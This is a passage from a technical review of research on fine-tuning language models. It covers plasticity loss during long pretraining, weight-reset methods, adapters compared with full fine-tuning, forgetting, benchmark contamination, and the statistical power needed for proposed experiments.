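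Han and colleagues attribute this to greater plasticity, but they measured plasticity by the score after fine-tuning, which also depends on what the base model had already learned. They found that stronger decay made it easier for a linear classifier to identify a text's topic or sentiment from the base model's activations. The model may therefore have started with more useful features without being more plastic.

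The results may not carry over to the largest models. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the same λ was best before and after fine-tuning, though a finer search might have found different values. Even 140 tokens per parameter is far below the roughly 1,900 used for Llama 3 8B. Han and colleagues expect that a much lower pretraining loss could outweigh the benefit of stronger decay in very large or heavily trained models.

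### When models become slower to learn

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, more directly measured the ability to learn. They trained GPT-style models of 5 to 314 million parameters (not counting embeddings) on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

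More pretraining helped most of the models learn Vietnamese at first, but every model eventually began to get worse at it. This happened later in larger models, roughly according to

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by about 77%. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and after 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The second prediction is very uncertain, since it concerns a model 22 times larger than any they trained.

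Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that these predictions are consistent with Springer and colleagues' results for OLMo models of both sizes. The agreement is encouraging, but it could be a coincidence, because the two studies measured different things and a model can forget more during fine-tuning without learning more slowly.

Pretraining can also remain a net benefit after the decline starts. For the 27-million-parameter model, the formula puts the start at about 90 billion tokens, but only after 320 billion did the model become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been after its first cycle. The effects were also small. The largest model's score improved by just over 1.5% before it began to decline, and which language came just before the Vietnamese test often mattered more than the loss of plasticity.

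Ordinary pretraining doesn't switch abruptly between languages, so the team also trained three of the smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight. These models also lost plasticity, though the 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion to fall below its first result. This makes the finding more relevant to ordinary pretraining. However, the team kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, whereas developers usually lower it during a run. The experiments don't show whether lowering it would delay the decline.

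The cause is also unclear. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the MLP units became nearly inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model got worse without any increase in inactive units after its fifth cycle. Weights tended to grow during training, which would fit the benefit of weight decay, but in the 106-million-parameter model they shrank on average for twelve cycles while its ability to learn declined.

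### Resetting part of what the model learned

If trained weights make a poor starting point, a developer could reset them before further training. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, look for a reset that keeps as much of the old model as possible. Their method replaces each weight matrix W with the nearest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1:

W' = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

This keeps the matrix's directions but sets all its singular values to 1. A matrix with singular values of 3, 1 and 0.2 would still act in the same three directions, but with equal strength in each. Han, Park and colleagues use an approximation that evens out the strengths in a few steps. They argue that this makes training more stable and leaves fewer units inactive.

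FIRE was tested on a GPT model with about 100 million parameters, trained first on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then on a mixture of those articles and other web text. Resetting all the weights to random values before the second stage gave worse results than continuing from the pretrained weights. The gap narrowed when the first stage was longer, because the continued model then began the second stage from a worse starting point. FIRE did better than either resetting or continuing.

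How much a full reset hurts performance depends on how useful the earlier training was. In the same paper's Atari experiments, which used RL to train much simpler networks, a full reset was competitive with FIRE in two of three games. In the ossification experiments, starting from scratch worked better, but those models were about a hundred times smaller than this GPT model and had far more Python data than they could use.

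The language experiment is also unlike ordinary pretraining. WikiText-103 has only about 100 million tokens, and the model's loss on held-out text rose as the first stage continued, which suggests it was overfitting. FIRE may therefore have helped the model recover from too many passes over a small dataset, which is a different problem from any caused by training on trillions of tokens of mostly new text. The second stage also included the old data, so the test doesn't show how much the model would have forgotten without that data.

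### A poor start is different from a frozen one

Training could change all the weights in the OLMo, Python and Vietnamese experiments, so freezing can't have caused the damage. Suppose full fine-tuning reaches 60% from an early checkpoint and 57% from a late one, while an adapter on the frozen late checkpoint reaches 56%. A developer who compared the two methods only on the late checkpoint would see the 1-point loss from freezing but miss the 3-point loss from starting late.

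Freezing doesn't protect a sensitive model either, because an adapter's update disturbs it just as much as the same update from full fine-tuning would.

For continued pretraining on a modest amount of new text, a developer should nearly always start from the pretrained weights. Even in a 40-million-parameter model, they helped as much as adding hundreds of times the amount of new data, and the GPT model did worse after a full reset. If there is enough new text to train a model from scratch, testing both options is worthwhile, at least for small models.

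The safest way to choose among several checkpoints is to fine-tune each one briefly and compare the results, because the one with the lowest loss before fine-tuning may not be the best starting point. Springer and colleagues also suggest replaying old data or, as Wortsman and colleagues did, averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning, but didn't test either remedy on overtrained models.

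Whether to freeze the pretrained weights is a separate decision. Training all the weights avoids the capacity limit of a small adapter, but the model may still forget more because it was pretrained for so long.

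## Experiments that could separate the explanations

The controlled comparisons so far each leave something out. Some take their full fine-tuning scores from another paper, some use one learning rate for every method, and few measure both old and new skills in the same models. A better test would train one base model with several methods, tune each method's hyperparameters separately, and use tasks that differ in how much the model already knows.

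### Six ways to train one model

The main experiment would have six arms, all with the same data and the same reward:

- a constant steering vector at the end of each layer
- a rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix
- a rank-256 adapter on every weight matrix
- full fine-tuning
- full fine-tuning with a penalty on weight distance
- full fine-tuning with a penalty on KL divergence

If L is the ordinary training loss, θ₀ the pretrained weights and π₀ the base model, the last two arms minimise

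L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² and L(θ) + β KL(π‖π₀),

where λ and β set the strength of the penalty.

Researchers have already run parts of this experiment, but no published study seems to combine all six arms. Cai and colleagues compared vectors, LoRA and full training, but used distillation from a teacher. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates and three random seeds at each update size, but took their full-training scores from elsewhere. Rath and colleagues ran SFT with and without a KL penalty, and first-try accuracy on GSM8K was 57.4% with the penalty and 57.1% without it. Testing a range of penalty strengths would be more informative, because a single penalty may be too weak to have any effect or can be strong enough to prevent learning.

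An experiment comparing a small adapter with full fine-tuning can't match both data and compute, because the adapter takes only about two thirds as much compute per token. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B learned progressively longer reasoning tasks. A rank-8 adapter reached the final stage with 0.95 times the compute of full fine-tuning but 1.56 times as many updates. The adapter therefore looks worse when updates are matched and slightly better when compute is matched. Each method had only one run, so the ratios are rough.

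### Tasks with different amounts to learn

The first tier of tasks would be problems that the base model solves in, say, 1% to 20% of its tries. The second would be new combinations of operations the base model can already do one at a time, like Qu's string puzzles. The third would be knowledge absent from pretraining, such as a language that a program generates after the model's release.

*ConlangBench* (2026) comes close to the third tier. It trained a separate adapter for each of eight constructed languages, including Esperanto and Klingon, and saved a checkpoint each time the number of training tokens doubled. But plenty of text about these languages is available online, so the base models had probably seen some of it.

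An invented language might also be too small to fill an adapter. Five thousand words of six random letters contain about 141,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has room for about 6 million. To test storage, the experiment should add growing numbers of random facts, such as eight-digit ID numbers with 26.4 bits each:

| Trained part of Llama-3.1-8B | Trained numbers | Bits, at 2 per number | ID numbers that fit |
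|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per layer | 131,072 | 0.26 million | 10,000 |
| Rank-1 adapter | 3 million | 6 million | 230,000 |
| Rank-256 adapter | 0.70 billion | 1.4 billion | 53 million |

If each method falls behind full fine-tuning near its own limit, storage is the likely cause. If the vectors already fail at 500 facts, the form of the correction or the training is a better explanation.

Pletenev and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters on 1 to 3,000 unknown facts, far fewer than such an adapter should be able to hold. They added paraphrases or facts the model already knew, because adapters learn bare new facts poorly. The natural extension is to use up to a million facts and also train all the weights on the same examples.

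### What each claim predicts

These are the predictions of the three claims from the opening section:

| Task | Freezing limits learning | Changing weights destroys old skills | Data or reward sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills the model sometimes shows | Full fine-tuning leads slightly, and vectors come last | Small losses, because small updates are enough | All tuned arms tie, and a better reward raises them all |
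| New combinations of skills | Vectors and rank 1 fall behind, even if full solutions appear in training | Larger losses, which the weight-distance penalty reduces | All arms fail until solutions appear in training, then all improve |
| Invented language and new facts | Each small arm falls behind near its storage limit | The largest losses, worst in full fine-tuning without a penalty | RL teaches almost nothing in any arm, and more text helps them all |

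A tie on the first tier is weak evidence against the first claim, which predicts only a small gap there. A tie after a million new facts would be much stronger evidence. The second claim is about old skills, so it could be true alongside either of the others. If the KL penalty protected old skills and the weight-distance penalty didn't, when both reached the same score on the new task, then changes in behaviour would matter more than changes in the weights.

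The third claim also needs a test in which the reward varies. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with AI judges that score answers against a list of criteria. It trained with two single judges and with a combination of judges, at matched compute, and measured the average reward on 1,000 test items:

| Reward during training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
| First single judge | 0.296 | 0.295 |
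| Second single judge | 0.317 | 0.295 |
| Combined judges | 0.330 | 0.295 |

A better reward helped only full fine-tuning, as the first claim predicts, and the paper suggests that adapter capacity was the limit. That would be surprising, since a rank-32 adapter can normally store far more information than an RL run provides. Too low a learning rate for the adapter could produce the same pattern. The LoRA answers were also only a quarter to half as long, which could easily have lowered their checklist scores.

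### Matching outputs or matching weights

The second experiment would test whether forgetting depends on how much the model's outputs change or how much its weights change. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence, which measures the change in outputs, predicts forgetting much better than weight distance does. But this is a correlation across runs, so another difference between the runs could have caused both the divergence and the forgetting.

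A stronger test would compare pairs of models that match on either KL divergence or weight distance but differ on the other. To match KL divergence, an experimenter could train with several weight-distance penalties, save many checkpoints, and pick two with the same divergence and new-task score but very different weight distances. To match weight distance, they could scale the weight updates of two trained models to the same length, by interpolating with the pretrained weights, and compare models whose divergences differ. The scaled models may differ in how well they do the new task, so this comparison needs many pairs.

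The divergence should be measured on new prompts, because on old prompts it is close to a direct measure of forgetting. The evidence on new prompts is mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that higher divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. Each correlation covered only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 four times out of five would take about 29 models.

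### Taking a finished update apart

The third experiment would split an update into parts, such as attention and MLP changes, early and late layers, or strong and weak singular directions. The experimenter would add each part by itself to the base model, then remove only that part from the post-trained model, and measure old and new skills each time.

Testing parts only by adding them one at a time, or only by removing them one at a time from the finished model, can mislead. For example, if two parts each add 2 points alone but 15 points together, adding them separately makes both look nearly useless, but removing either one from the finished model lowers the score by 13 points.

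If removing part of the weight update restores old skills and leaves the new one intact, the forgetting caused by that part was avoidable. If every part that carries the new skill also causes losses, the trade-off is harder to avoid. Shuttleworth and colleagues ran a version of this test when they weakened intruder dimensions in LoRA, and interpolation treats the whole update as one part. The same test is still needed on RL and full fine-tuning updates, with old skills measured as broadly as Thede and colleagues did. It should also remove random parts of equal size, to show how much damage any removal of that size would do.

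### Larger models and longer runs

The fourth experiment would repeat the main one at several model sizes and with much longer RL. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of full fine-tuning's performance. They suggest that trillion-parameter models may need only a handful for many tasks, but that is a long extrapolation.

Long runs would also test the storage argument for RL. With 256 problems per step and 16 answers to each, right-or-wrong rewards supply at most 4,096 bits per step. The rewards from about 1,500 steps could fill a rank-1 adapter's 6 million bits, if it had to store all of them. Over 10,000 steps, they would supply up to 41 million bits. If rank 1 still matched full fine-tuning, the model would need only a fraction of the information in the rewards. If rank 1 fell behind, a short comparison would have missed a limitation of small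 adapters.

Each of the six arms should be run from both an early and a late pretraining checkpoint. Otherwise, a limit from pretraining could lower scores in all six arms and go unnoticed.

The main experiment alone takes 150 runs, before repeating any with new seeds. Three strengths for each penalty give ten set-ups, and each is run at five learning rates on three tiers. A model of one to four billion parameters would be a sensible place to start.

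### Learning rates and borrowed baselines

Setting LoRA's learning rate at ten times the full fine-tuning rate isn't enough to make a comparison of the two methods fair. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared them on detecting unsafe prompts, with rates of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 points. The best rate for each method was a quarter of the one used, so the ratio of ten was right. But using the higher rates lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, a difference large enough to account for the whole gap.

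The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of adapter. He and colleagues found that variants with different starting values beat plain LoRA at low learning rates but lost the advantage, sometimes sharply, at higher ones. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that LoRA and its variants perform similarly once each one's learning rate is well tuned, and that PiSSA consistently needs a lower rate than plain LoRA. PiSSA's need for a lower rate may partly explain why it did so badly in Yin and colleagues' RL experiments.

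Tuning introduces its own bias if experimenters report the winning run's score as the final result. Suppose five learning rates are equally good and chance moves each score by about 2 points. The best of the five scores will then be about 2.3 points too high on average. Experimenters should instead choose the rate on one set of problems, train again with new seeds, and report the new results.

Every model in the comparison, including the starting model, should take the same tests with the same answer checker, and the starting model should also get the prompt format that suits it best. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on RL and found that most had significantly under-reported the scores of the models before RL. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than a properly tested starting model.

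### Problems the model has seen before

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for signs that models had seen common maths benchmarks in pretraining. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and checked how often it wrote the rest exactly:

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
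| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

They report similar results for Qwen3. Memorisation could bias a comparison towards small updates, because a model needs to learn very little to produce an answer it has memorised. Problems meant for the second tier would then belong in the first.

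The TinyLoRA results hint at this, but not consistently. With 13 trained numbers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 74% of the full-training gain on MATH-500 and only 11% on Minerva. But with 196 numbers, the maths model got 56% of the gain on Minerva and became slightly worse on MATH-500. Minerva also covers different material, so contamination isn't the only possible reason for the first result.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues also trained models with random rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the gain must have come from something else, such as memorised answers or learning the expected format. Each RL arm should therefore have a matching run with random rewards, to show how much of its gain depends on the reward being correct.

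To avoid contamination, Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement on these problems, and they conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. The evidence is suggestive, but long arithmetic also differs from competition maths in other ways. With correct rewards, the Qwen model's average reward after training exceeded its best of 16 tries before training, while Llama's did not. The program would suit the second tier well because each problem combines simple operations and it can keep generating new ones.

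### How small a difference a test can show

Suppose two models each score about 80% on 500 problems. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points, and the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is 2.5 points. The scores must therefore differ by about 5 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

On a 30-problem AIME test, each problem is worth 3.3 points. *SRPO* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning scored 73.3% and a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of that score, a gap of 1.6 points, or about half a problem. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found that changing only the random seed produced a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points in first-try accuracy. The variation was largest on small tests such as the AIME.

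*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing the models problem by problem. This removes much of the noise, because the same problems are usually hard for both models. The standard method for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test, which uses only the problems that exactly one model gets right (*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, 2020). If 50 of 500 problems are of this kind, a split of 33 to 17 is statistically significant, so a difference of 3.2 points is enough instead of 5.

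Sampling more answers to each problem helps too. Miller's formula for the smallest difference that a test will detect 80% of the time is

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/n).

Here n is the number of problems and K is the number of answers to each. ω² measures how much the gap between the models' true success rates varies from problem to problem, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure the randomness of each model's answers. In Miller's example with 198 problems, using ten answers per problem instead of one reduces δ from 13.2 points to 7.5. Under the same assumptions, using 1,000 problems with 16 answers to each would make a difference of 3.2 points detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that paired comparison can reveal differences several times smaller when answers are very random.

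The third claim predicts a tie, which is harder to establish than a difference because a test that finds no significant gap may be too small to detect one. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* set a margin of 2 points in advance and tested whether the gap was smaller than that. Even with 15 runs per method, its main test was inconclusive. If two equally good models each give one answer per problem, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the problems, it takes about 2,100 problems to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 2 points.

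More test problems don't remove the variation between training runs. For LoRA on a 35-billion-parameter model, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimated that detecting a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 runs per arm, and a 3.2-point effect about 40. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs, but they seem to rest on three runs, so they are very uncertain. Rath and colleagues calculated that they could detect a difference of about 2 points with two or three runs per method on a much smaller model. The variation evidently depends on the model and task, so an experimenter should measure it in a few pilot runs before deciding how many runs each arm needs.
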